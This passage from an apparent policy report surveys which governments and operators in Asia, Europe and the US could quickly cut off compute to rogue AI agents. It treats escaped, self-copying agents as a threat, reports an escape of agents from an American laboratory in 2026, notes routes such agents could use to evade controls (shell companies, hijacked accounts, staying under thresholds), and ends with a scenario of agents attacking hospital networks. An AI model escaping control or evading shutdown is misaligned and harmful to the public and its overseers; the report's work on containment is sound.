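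Official figures on GPU use are hard to reconcile. A government reply to parliament in August listed 237 approved projects with 9.3 million GPU hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 GPUs running together could supply that many hours in about ten days. But IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the subsidies allocated at ₹13.3 billion, enough to pay in full for about 115 million hours at the average price. The 9.3 million figure may leave out the companies training large models, which use far more computing time than other projects.

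If each of the program's 38,231 chips were as powerful as an H100, they would make up about 0.2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The program therefore matters mainly to a coalition that wants to stop every copy of an agent.

### Fourteen operators and one government

The first round of bidding approved ten providers, the second added four, and the third added none. Business Standard and Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* both give the total as 14, and the latter places the providers' data centers in six cities, but the August reply to parliament gives 15. Nine companies have qualified for the technical stage of a fourth round, and at least three of them, Paradigmit, RackBank and UrsaCompute, appear to be new. If all three won contracts, the total would rise to 17 or 18.

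Each new provider adds another company that investigators have to reach, with its own staff, records and security. As a rough illustration, suppose that each company has a 95% chance of finding and stopping a rogue agent within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that 14 companies all succeed is then 49%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because one clear government order could help all the companies, and a flaw in shared software could cause them all to fail.

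An additional government may want its own evidence, refuse to act, or ask for something in return, and hiring more engineers will not solve these problems. By contrast, India's providers may be slow or careless, but none has a legal right to veto an order from New Delhi.

Some of the 14 also depend on American companies. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* reports that Vensysco and Locuz offer GPUs through Amazon's cloud, Ishan Infotech through Oracle's and Netmagic through Google's. The Indian companies deal with the customers, but the American companies probably run the machines. If so, the US government could cut off access to some of the program's chips without the Indian government's help. Yotta, E2E Networks and others run their own GPUs, so the US government would need their cooperation or the Indian government's.

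Foreign ownership complicates matters further. Gorilla Technology, a British-based company, is deploying GPUs with Yotta in India, according to Rediff's *Gorilla Technology Boosts AI Infrastructure Collaboration With Yotta* (2026). If Gorilla owns chips that Yotta operates, Britain might have legal authority over Gorilla, but Yotta's staff would still be the ones able to cut off a customer.

### The clusters announced around the Delhi summit

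India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and companies used it to announce much larger systems. India now has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country in CNAS's index, and four of them are infrastructure programs that it added in the first half of 2026. The main systems announced at the summit and in the months after it are:

| System | Size | Last reported status | Likely operator |
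|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta, Greater Noida and Navi Mumbai | 20,736 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs | Due by August 2026 | Yotta |
| Yotta, Delhi | 95,000 Nvidia GPUs | Order in preparation, opening planned for mid-2027 | Yotta |
| AM Intelligence, Hyderabad | About 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | Ordered, delivery planned for early 2027 | AM Intelligence |
| National supercomputer with G42 and Cerebras | 8 exaflops | No date announced | Not announced |
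| Government data center, Delhi | About 1.1 exaflops | Ordered | National Informatics Centre, a government agency |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. An H100 does about a thousandth of that at the precision commonly used to train models. If the announcements use the same precision, the two public systems would have the computing power of about 9,000 H100s.

Yotta (2026) said in February that it had more than 10,000 GPUs running and would add 8,000 within a quarter, before the 20,736 new ones arrived. It promised more than 10,000 of the new GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission. Nvidia will use some of the others for its own cloud service, under a four-year contract worth over $1 billion. The Indian and American governments could each stop work on Nvidia's share, but only Yotta and the Indian government could act quickly on the rest.

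Yotta's Delhi plan deserves more caution. In Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026), chief executive Sunil Gupta says the company is ordering 50,000 Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s for a 120-megawatt data center. The Saudi company Humain needs 84 megawatts for about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs. At that rate, 120 megawatts would support fewer than 40,000 of Yotta's 95,000 GPUs, so the company would need much more power or another site for the rest.

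India's planned national supercomputer would involve three governments. The partners are G42, an Emirati company; Cerebras, an American chipmaker; and the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, an Indian state research organization. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42, Mohamed Bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner* (2026) promises "India-defined governance frameworks" and says all data will stay under Indian jurisdiction. It does not specify whose engineers will have the administrator passwords. If G42 keeps remote access, Abu Dhabi might be able to help switch the machine off, though India could still do so alone.

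Indian companies are also starting to build abroad. AM Intelligence plans a gigawatt of capacity across India, the United States, Finland and Malaysia, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Firm AM Intelligence Places Order For 9,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin*. If it operates those sites itself, the Indian government will become the home government for data centers in three other countries. The United States and Malaysia already have large numbers of accelerators, so the company would add at most Finland to the list of host governments, but it would give India a way to act outside its borders.

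### State governments with their own GPUs

Indian states have begun their own programs. Gujarat opened a shared GPU service in September 2026 for government departments, public institutions and selected start-ups, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). A state company, Gujarat Informatics Limited, manages the GPUs and allocates them centrally. CNAS also lists new projects in Tamil Nadu and Odisha.

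Like other regional projects, these state projects add operators but no national government. They could still cause delay, since a state run by the opposition might ask the national government for proof before shutting down a service its departments use. Gujarat's central allocation should make a shutdown technically easy, because one company knows which department has which GPUs.

### Japan's subsidies for domestic clouds

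Japan's economy ministry, METI, helps companies buy computing hardware. The subsidies fall under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, which is meant to secure supplies of essential goods and services. The government added cloud computing to the goods and services the law covers, partly because foreign companies dominate Japan's cloud market. A company submits a plan for expanding supply, and METI pays part of the cost if it approves the plan.

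In 2023 METI approved its first subsidies for AI computing, for Sakura Internet and SoftBank. Much larger ones followed in April and May 2024:

| Recipient | Maximum subsidy approved in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | ¥50.1 billion |
| SoftBank | ¥42.1 billion |
| KDDI | ¥10.2 billion |
| Highreso | ¥7.7 billion |
| Rutilea | ¥2.5 billion |
| GMO Internet Group | ¥1.9 billion |

The total is about ¥114 billion, or roughly $750 million at the exchange rates of the time. The program supports six operators under one government, and each owns its machines and finds its own customers. Sakura planned to have about 10,000 GPUs by the end of 2027. SoftBank said in July 2025 that it already had more than 10,000, which it uses for its own models as well as for customers.

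According to Business Standard, SoftBank also leads Noetra, a consortium that announced in July 2026 that it would buy 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI model for robots. That is more chips than SoftBank had in total a year earlier, and they are a newer, much more powerful generation. A consortium that trains its own model has less reason to rent chips to strangers than a cloud company does, so rogue agents would more likely have to break in.

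The subsidies give the Japanese state only indirect power over how companies use the chips. METI can require reports on an approved plan and withdraw its approval if a company does not follow it. Japan's general law on subsidies also restricts using subsidized equipment for purposes contrary to the grant, or transferring it without permission. These rules let officials punish a company afterward, for example by reclaiming money, but they were not written to let a minister order a company to disconnect a customer within the hour.

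A Japanese company would probably cooperate if the government asked, since it would have little to gain from protecting a rogue agent and might want another subsidy. Cooperation may be harder to get for chips outside the program, such as those in the Osaka data center that the Chinese company Tencent rents, because METI has no subsidy to withdraw there.

### South Korea's national GPU purchases

South Korea's government buys GPUs with public money and places them with private cloud companies. In July 2025 the science ministry chose three companies to install about 13,000 of them, at a cost of ₩1.46 trillion, or a little over $1 billion:

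| Company | Planned GPUs |
|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 Nvidia B200s |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 Nvidia H200s |
| Kakao | 2,424 Nvidia B200s |

If a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s, the purchase equals roughly 26,000 H100s. It involves about a third as many chips as India has promised, but the two programs may be fairly close in computing power because India's total includes older and weaker chips.

The government allocates much of this capacity to universities, start-ups and the teams building national AI models, so it has a reason to keep records of users, as IndiaAI does. It would need to contact only three companies. If each had a 95% chance of succeeding, as in the Indian example, there would be an 86% chance that all three would succeed.

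South Korea's public program is smaller than what Korean companies are buying for themselves. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs. Up to 50,000 were for the government, up to 50,000 each for Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group, and 60,000 for Naver. The four companies would therefore get about four-fifths of the planned chips and use many of them in their own factories and research.

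Even a national project can run on privately owned chips. SK Telecom's A.X K1 model is part of a government program, but CNAS reports that the company bought the H200 GPUs for it. Officials who checked only state-funded chips would miss these GPUs. They would also have to check regional projects, such as the one CNAS lists in Ulsan.

Completely denying compute to rogue AI would therefore also involve the South Korean government and several large operators. American companies supply nearly all the chips, but Korean companies run them, so the US government would need help from the Korean government or those companies to stop a rogue agent quickly.

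### Malaysia and Indonesia between American and Chinese suppliers

In Malaysia, foreign companies matter more than the state. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have all invested in data centers there, and Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, rent a lot of capacity in the southern state of Johor. The largest early domestic project was also private. In December 2023 the conglomerate YTL announced a $4.3 billion plan to build AI data centers in Johor with Nvidia. The government's plans are smaller. Its 2026 budget included about 2 billion ringgit (a little under $500 million) for a sovereign AI cloud, and CNAS lists a separate project in the state of Sarawak.

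Malaysia's government has tried to satisfy both the United States and China, sometimes awkwardly. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend accelerators for a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks within about a day, after they drew attention in Washington.

Two months later Malaysia began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. The rule responded to American worries about smuggling, and it may help officials learn where chips are. But it applies only when hardware leaves the country, so a Chinese company or a rogue agent could rent accelerators in Johor without needing a permit.

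The Malaysian government could order a shutdown at any data center in Johor, whether an American, Chinese or Malaysian company runs it. That makes Malaysia useful to a coalition even though its own computing program is small.

Indonesia also hosts cloud regions run by both American companies (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and Chinese ones (Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei). If the American and Chinese governments both agreed to deny compute to rogue AI, they could do so on these companies' machines without the Indonesian government's help. Agreement between the two would matter more in Indonesia than in a country that hosts only one side's companies.

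The chips that would remain belong largely to telecommunications companies. Indosat, which Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison jointly control, announced a $200 million AI center with Nvidia in 2024. Indosat's subsidiary Lintasarta sells GPU time to Indonesian customers under the name GPU Merdeka, after the Indonesian word for independence. The Indonesian state owns only a small part of Indosat, and the cloud's chip supplier is American, but Indosat's staff in Indonesia run the service.

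In 2025 Indosat reportedly bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips so that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, could use them from China. American rules barred the sale of such chips to China but did not clearly prohibit renting them abroad. INF Tech could stop its own programs, but if it lost control of them or an intruder took over its account, investigators would have to ask Indosat or the Indonesian government to cut the connection.

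## The record in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union

In India and South Korea, the national government has authority over every data center in the public program. In the European Union (EU), an EU body may own a supercomputer that a national laboratory runs and a regional government partly funds. The EU is considering a law that would keep foreign cloud providers out of the most sensitive public work, which could weaken American control over some European data centers.

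Europe 2031 forecasts that the whole continent will have only about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of 2026, roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power. Europe's GPUs, like India's, matter mainly to a coalition that wants to stop every copy of a rogue agent, but many more governments control Europe's.

### France's public machines and Mistral's private ones

GENCI, a public company, buys supercomputers for French researchers, and public laboratories run them:

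| System | Accelerators | Operator | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, near Paris | 1,456 Nvidia H100s and some older GPUs | IDRIS, part of the national research center CNRS | Running |
| Adastra, Montpellier | About 1,350 AMD MI250Xs, and 112 MI300As in Adastra2 | CINES | Running |
| Alice Recoque, south of Paris | AMD MI430Xs | CEA, the atomic energy commission | Installation due to start in 2026 |

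Researchers from universities and industry can use Adastra2 if they win time through a national allocation process, according to CNAS. The French government can easily control Jean Zay and Adastra, because public bodies own and run them. Controlling Alice Recoque is more complicated, because the EU is paying half of its cost of about €550 million, and Dutch and Greek institutions belong to the consortium behind it.

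These machines are small compared with the private clusters that French companies are building. In June 2025 Mistral, France's leading AI developer, announced a cloud service with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in a data center south of Paris. Those chips would equal about 45,000 H100s, roughly 30 times the number in Jean Zay. Mistral sells computing time to businesses and governments, so a rogue agent could gain access to its chips more easily than to a research machine.

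Mistral also plans to spend €1.2 billion on a site in Borlänge, Sweden, which it expects to open in 2027. Sweden will host the site and France is Mistral's home country, so either government might be able to cut off a customer there. American investors own part of Mistral, but because the company is French, the US government could not give it orders as it could Microsoft. A coalition to deny compute to rogue AI would therefore need another government to cover an operator like Mistral.

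### A French campus with an Emirati investor

In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build a large AI campus in France, with an investment of €30 billion to €50 billion. The partners later chose a site in Fouju, a village southeast of Paris, and set the capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. They planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028.

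The partners are MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company; Bpifrance, the French state investment bank; Mistral; and Nvidia. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, also chairs MGX. The governments of Abu Dhabi and France therefore both have a financial interest in the site, but they have very different powers over it.

French government officials can enter data centers in France and give orders to the staff. The grid company that supplies the power is publicly owned. In urgent cases, a prefect, who represents the national government locally, can requisition property and services to protect public safety.

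The Emirati government has an investor's powers through MGX, which can vote on the company's strategy, withhold money for later phases, and may have a contractual veto over some decisions. These powers would not entitle it to overrule a French safety order. If an order caused large losses, MGX might seek compensation, but that dispute would come long after the shutdown.

MGX could still delay enforcement. French officials might hesitate to shut a whole building if they feared losing the next few billion euros of investment, and managers might wait for their largest investor's approval before doing more than a narrow order required. The Emirates want such projects partly for income and influence, so Abu Dhabi would probably accept the removal of one rogue customer more readily than a long closure.

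The 2025 agreement could also give the Emirati government a legal role, because the two countries said they would create "virtual data embassies" similar to the one Taiwan and Paraguay plan. If part of the Fouju campus received that status, France might need Emirati consent to inspect or disconnect the machines there. Otherwise, the campus should count as a French site.

As in the Gulf, a fast shutdown also depends on who runs the accelerators. If Mistral runs them, Mistral or the French government would have to act.

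### German and British facilities

Germany and Britain both have large public research machines, along with commercial projects that their governments support:

| Facility | Accelerators | Operator | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Jülich | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Running since 2025 |
| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | About 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Deutsche Telekom | Running since early 2026 |
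| HammerHAI, Stuttgart | Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips | High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart | Waiting for its main system |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | University of Bristol | Running since 2025 |
| Dawn, Cambridge | 1,024 Intel GPUs | University of Cambridge | Running |
| Stargate UK | Up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs at first | Nscale, a British company | Reportedly paused by OpenAI in April 2026 |

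Each GH200 contains one GPU similar to an H100, so JUPITER is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s. Deutsche Telekom's cloud has fewer chips, but they are newer, so its computing power is about the same. Together the two systems have about 0.25% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

Deutsche Telekom's cloud is the more likely target for rogue agents because it sells capacity to businesses. The German government and its development bank own more than a quarter of the company, but they would not need their shares to stop a customer, because Germany is both the host and the home government. Ordinary police powers belong mostly to the 16 German states, so the first lawful order might come from a state such as Bavaria rather than the federal government.

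Faye (2026), in *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in*, reports that HammerHAI in Stuttgart designs its services so that customers can move from its public machines to a large commercial cloud and back. This helps start-ups that are outgrowing a public machine, but it would also help a rogue agent that had taken over a start-up's account, because the tools for restarting elsewhere would already be in place. Investigators would have to check both providers before declaring the agent stopped.

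The center's managing director, Bastian Koller, said in an interview with theCUBE Research that customers could not wait ten years for a sovereign processor and that the center had to focus on data. In the meantime, the center will keep depending on American chips.

Britain's AI plan divides the computing power the country needs into three tiers, according to Chatham House. The first is publicly owned or allocated, the second is private but located in Britain, and the third is abroad with foreign partners. The British government could order a shutdown in the first two, but in the third it is only a customer and would have to ask the operator or another government.

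Isambard-AI and Dawn are in the first tier, and most of the planned growth is in the second. For example, Nscale is building a site at Loughton, near London, with more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs for Microsoft. If Microsoft manages the work on those GPUs, the American government could also restrict their use. Britain has left the EU, so it counts as a separate government whether one counts the EU as one government or several.

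### Who can stop a EuroHPC machine

The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. Its members include the EU, represented by the European Commission, and more than 30 countries. The Commission holds half the votes on the governing board, and the participating countries hold the other half.

An AI Factory combines a EuroHPC supercomputer for AI with a support service for companies and researchers. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 in 16 EU countries. EuroHPC typically pays up to half the cost, and national or regional governments pay the rest. EuroHPC owns the largest machines, including JUPITER, and shares ownership of some others with the institutions that host them.

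The planned 1HealthAI machine in Spain has European, national and regional funders. CNAS lists its lead sponsors as EuroHPC, the Spanish science ministry and the regional government of Galicia, and puts its budget at about $97 million. The Galician government also co-owns the computing center that will run it.

The EU and the host country divide computing time roughly in proportion to their funding. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share, and the host country allocates its own. Start-ups and small companies can use the EU's share for free for civilian AI projects, but they must apply and describe their work. A shorter procedure covers requests of up to 50,000 GPU hours, which is enough to run 23 GPUs for three months. That is ten times the limit for automatic approval in India's program.

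Several bodies could stop a rogue agent on one of these machines:

- The computing center can suspend the user's account under its terms of access. It needs no government order, and this would nearly always be the fastest way.
- The host country's authorities can order the center to act. The center is usually a public institution under national law, with staff who live in the country.
- EuroHPC can withdraw time that it allocated, and as an owner it can instruct the center under their hosting agreement. It has less control over a user who got time from the national share.

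The other countries in EuroHPC can vote on its policies, but none of them can control how a machine in Germany or Spain is run. A jointly owned machine can therefore be shut down without the consent of all its owners.

EU ownership could matter if the center refused, because a government might then need permission from the EU's Court of Justice to seize a EuroHPC machine. A protocol to the EU treaties bars legal or administrative measures of constraint against EU property without the court's permission, and EuroHPC has the same protection. An order to close one user's account is probably not a measure against the machine itself, so the protection should rarely be an obstacle.

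The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) could spread single projects over more machines. It would let the Commission name "frontier AI priority projects" in which at least three member states pool computing time, and the EU would at least match their contribution if it had enough capacity. A rogue agent that took over such a project could have approved accounts in several countries, but the project would have a list of its machines, so investigators would know where to look.

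### The planned gigafactories

The European Union plans to build AI gigafactories next. The Commission's original design gave each about 100,000 advanced chips. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November 2026 that Europe plans seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

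All seven gigafactories together would cost about as much as the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI expects to cost $37.9 billion. If each had 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's GB300, together they would have about 1.75 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly 9% of the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but it would be only about 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2027 if that stock kept tripling each year.

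Private companies will have a much larger role in the gigafactories than in the AI Factories. The EU will pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host countries must contribute at least as much. Private investors will probably pay for most of the rest and will want to sell capacity, so a gigafactory will be more open to outsiders than JUPITER. The nationality of the company that runs it will matter more than the EU's minority contribution.

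### Four levels of cloud sovereignty

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. According to the proposal, three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

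The act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria:

| Level | Can a foreign company control the provider? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | The provider has an EU establishment and normally keeps equipment and data in the EU. It assesses itself. |
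| 2 | Yes | Independent auditors check that no foreign government or company can disrupt the service or get at customers' data. Staff must be in the EU. |
| 3 | Only if the Commission has approved the foreign country | Staff must be EU citizens. |
| 4 | No | No foreign country or company may have effective control over the software either. |

The criteria cover software but not hardware, so even a level 4 provider could run entirely on Nvidia chips.

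Member states would decide which level each sensitive public activity needs and reassess every two years. The Commission could overrule a choice it considered inappropriate. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that the system builds on national schemes such as France's SecNumCloud, which already certifies clouds that foreign companies do not control.

The act is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve it. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported on November 11 that Parliament had presented a report on it, and the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated a week later, still lists it as legislation in progress. The rules would apply one year after the act enters into force, so they could hardly take effect before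 late 2027.

Several European organizations support the act, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Nine days after the act was published, a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended, which gave supporters an unexpected argument. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* describes the suspension as a concrete demonstration of Europe's dependence.

### Would the act weaken American authority?

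Huynh's *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (2026) argues that the act would shield sensitive work from the CLOUD Act, an American law that makes US providers hand over data they store abroad. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) goes further, saying no American provider could legally meet the new standards. If that were true of all four levels, the US government could no longer reach any public-sector cloud in the EU through American providers.

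The act's text does not support the stronger claim. Level 1 allows American ownership and has no rule against foreign orders to cut off a customer. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, write that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at this level. They also find that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" services involving large American providers.

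Level 2 would still change how a denial worked. Suppose a rogue agent took over a German ministry's account on a level 2 cloud run by Microsoft, and the US government ordered Microsoft to close the account. Microsoft would have promised auditors that no foreign government could disrupt the service. Foreign sanctions and similar measures could bind the company only if they were "legitimate under the national laws of Member States or Union law".

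The simplest solution would be for a German authority to issue its own order. That would make the shutdown lawful, but it would require a second government's agreement. Microsoft's European staff could probably remove an intruder as a normal security measure without any government order. This would be difficult if the company was unsure that the program was rogue, or if the ministry wanted to keep its account open.

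At levels 3 and 4, the US government would usually have no American operator to instruct. The Commission can approve a foreign country for level 3 only if that country has no laws that could force a provider to disrupt its service. The United States is unlikely to qualify, since its sanctions can force providers to do this.

The act would probably affect only a small amount of computing power. As a rough illustration, suppose public bodies use a fifth of Europe's AI computing power and 30% of that moves to level 2 or higher. With Europe at 5% of the world total, the act would affect about 0.3% of that total. Commercial customers, including most companies that rent GPUs, could keep using American clouds.

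ICLE's *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* casts doubt on whether even this much independence is realistic, because Europe needs foreign chips, AI models and software. That is a good argument about Europe's long-term independence, but foreign suppliers' influence works too slowly to matter much in an emergency.

The act's other aims could eventually have a larger effect. If Europe tripled its data center capacity and European companies ran most of the new sites, the American government would lose influence over commercial computing too. But the act doesn't require European companies to hold a set share of the market, and its faster permits would also help American companies build.

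### One government or 27

Whether the EU counts as one government or 27 depends on who can give a binding order to a data center. EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and national authorities control the police, the courts and emergency powers over buildings and electricity. The Commission has no general power to shut down a data center or disconnect its customers.

The proposed cloud act would not change this. Each provider would answer to the authority of the country where it has its main office. That authority could inspect premises, issue fines and order the provider to stop breaking the act. These powers enforce the sovereignty rules, which a provider would not necessarily break by hosting a rogue agent. An authority that received a request from another member state would have up to two months to report back.

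Tech Times also describes new emergency powers that Brussels would have over chipmakers' contracts during semiconductor shortages. These would affect chips that customers were waiting for, not chips already running.

The EU can sometimes bind every member at once, which is the best argument for counting it as one government. In March 2022 the Council banned the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik throughout the EU, less than a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A similar measure could forbid every European operator to serve a rogue agent. But such sanctions need the consent of all 27 governments, including those that host few accelerators, and national authorities would then have to enforce the ban.

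Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can act alone to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model. Such an order would not reach copies that had already escaped onto someone else's machines.

EU law also makes cooperation easier among member states than among unrelated countries. Since August 2026, a court or prosecutor in one member state has been able to demand electronic evidence directly from a service provider in another. In emergencies, the provider must respond within eight hours. An authority in any member state can also order a company based in another to remove terrorist content within one hour, and the company's home authority can review the order afterward.

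A similar rule for rogue agents would bring the EU much closer to being one government, because a single national order could then reach operators in all 27 countries. No such rule exists for accelerators, so for a shutdown within hours it is safer to count each member state that hosts them separately. Counting the 16 countries chosen for AI Factories separately, instead of counting the EU as one, would alone add 15 governments to the number needed for a complete denial. The EU can issue one order for a ban that can wait several days, but only after its members have agreed.

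## Laws and past orders that show who can switch off a data center abroad

A European government can send police into a data center on its own territory. To stop a data center abroad, a government usually has to give an order to a company it can punish, such as the operator or the chip supplier. One such order took effect in about 90 minutes. Others give companies months to comply, or affect only chips that haven't shipped yet.

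### Territory, nationality and supply

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the international court in The Hague held that a state may not use its power in another state's territory without permission. A state may still make rules about what its own companies do abroad and punish them at home if they disobey. For instance, American officials can't enter a data center in Osaka and unplug a server without Japan's permission, but they can order a company in Seattle to close an account at that data center.

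The host government can use its police and courts directly, whatever the operator's nationality, but the process can be slow. In 2019 German police sent more than 600 officers to raid a data center that hosted criminal marketplaces from a former military bunker. The investigation before the raid had lasted several years, partly because prosecutors had to show that the operators knew what their customers were doing. In an emergency a government could skip that proof, but it would still need a legal basis, and many countries have no law for such a case. Malaysia said on November 12, 2026 that it was considering a law to oversee data centers and the use of advanced chips, according to 박지은 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준*, a Korean news report.

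The operator's home government has authority over the company's headquarters. In the United States, the main emergency law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can forbid American companies to serve a named person or organization. A cloud company then has to close that customer's accounts, and deliberately ignoring the order is a crime. Congress wrote the act with hostile governments and foreign criminals in mind, so it might be hard to apply to agents that escaped from an American laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The company might be able to act without an order, because cloud contracts generally let the provider suspend an account that is attacking others.

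In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, although neither India, the host country, nor the United States, Microsoft's home country, had imposed those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month. EU sanctions had briefly stopped a service in India, and pressure from inside India helped to restore it. Rogue agents would need only a few days of service to copy themselves elsewhere.

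The supplier government's main power is export control, which covers who may receive a chip. For years, American controls did not cover who used the chip afterward. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) found that this was legal even when the chips were in the United States.

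### Power over data and power over machines

Arguments about digital sovereignty often center on the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Under the act, investigators still need a warrant or similar order to get data stored abroad.

The CLOUD Act could help with the early steps of denying compute, for example by making an American provider reveal who opened an account in Frankfurt and which machines it uses. But the act gives no power to close an account or stop a machine. For that, Washington would have to rely on sanctions, export controls or the company's cooperation. A cloud that protects its customers' files from the CLOUD Act may therefore still have an American operator that can shut it down.

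Chinese security law has a similar gap. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to give police and security agencies the data they need. Neither law sets out a procedure for stopping a data center abroad. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict network traffic in an area of China during a serious incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Beijing would depend mostly on its considerable general influence over Chinese companies to stop a data center in another country.

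China's Data Security Law could also slow efforts to deny compute to a rogue AI. It requires companies to get official permission before giving foreign police or courts any data stored in China. If a Chinese cloud company kept the records for its Indonesian data centers in China, Indonesian investigators might have to wait for Beijing's approval before they could learn which machines to switch off.

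### The American rule on remote access

The United States narrowed its old position on rented chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

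The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s to reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by spreading a customer's work across them.

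The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a data center starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold after buying its chips, the owner or operator needs a license for the change. The United States is claiming authority over how foreign companies use machines they already own, but the rule relies on penalties and provides no technical means of switching the machines off. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

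The bureau also threatens host governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. This would give a government like Malaysia's a reason to police its data centers, though over months rather than hours.

The rule would do little directly against rogue agents, because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters and a rogue agent has none. Agents that rented chips through a shell company in Brazil, or took over a German manufacturer's account, would not trigger it. Even in a Chinese company's account, they could use about 330 B200s before the threshold applied, enough to run about 40 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy. The rule would probably help governments deny compute mainly because data centers have to find out who their customers are and who owns them, and investigators could use those records.

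### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would broaden the bureau's power by letting it regulate remote use of a controlled item the same way it regulates the item's export, with licenses and penalties. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

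The House bill had still not become law in mid-November 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it first. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. An earlier version of the House bill passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate.

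Tan notes that the act would cover data centers both in the United States and abroad, and would make cloud companies check that neither their buyers nor their end users were restricted. If the act passed, the bureau might be able to require every provider of American chips to get a license before serving a particular account. Such an order would have a clearer legal basis than one issued under the November rule, but a foreign operator could still ignore it and accept the penalties.

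### Tencent's chips in Osaka

Tencent rents about 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in an Osaka data center run by Datasection, a Japanese company, under a $1.2 billion deal. The chips have the computing power of about 34,500 H100s, less than 0.2% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Three governments have an interest in the chips, but none fully controls them.

Suppose Tencent tests AI agents on these chips, loses control of them, and they begin breaking into hospital networks in several countries.

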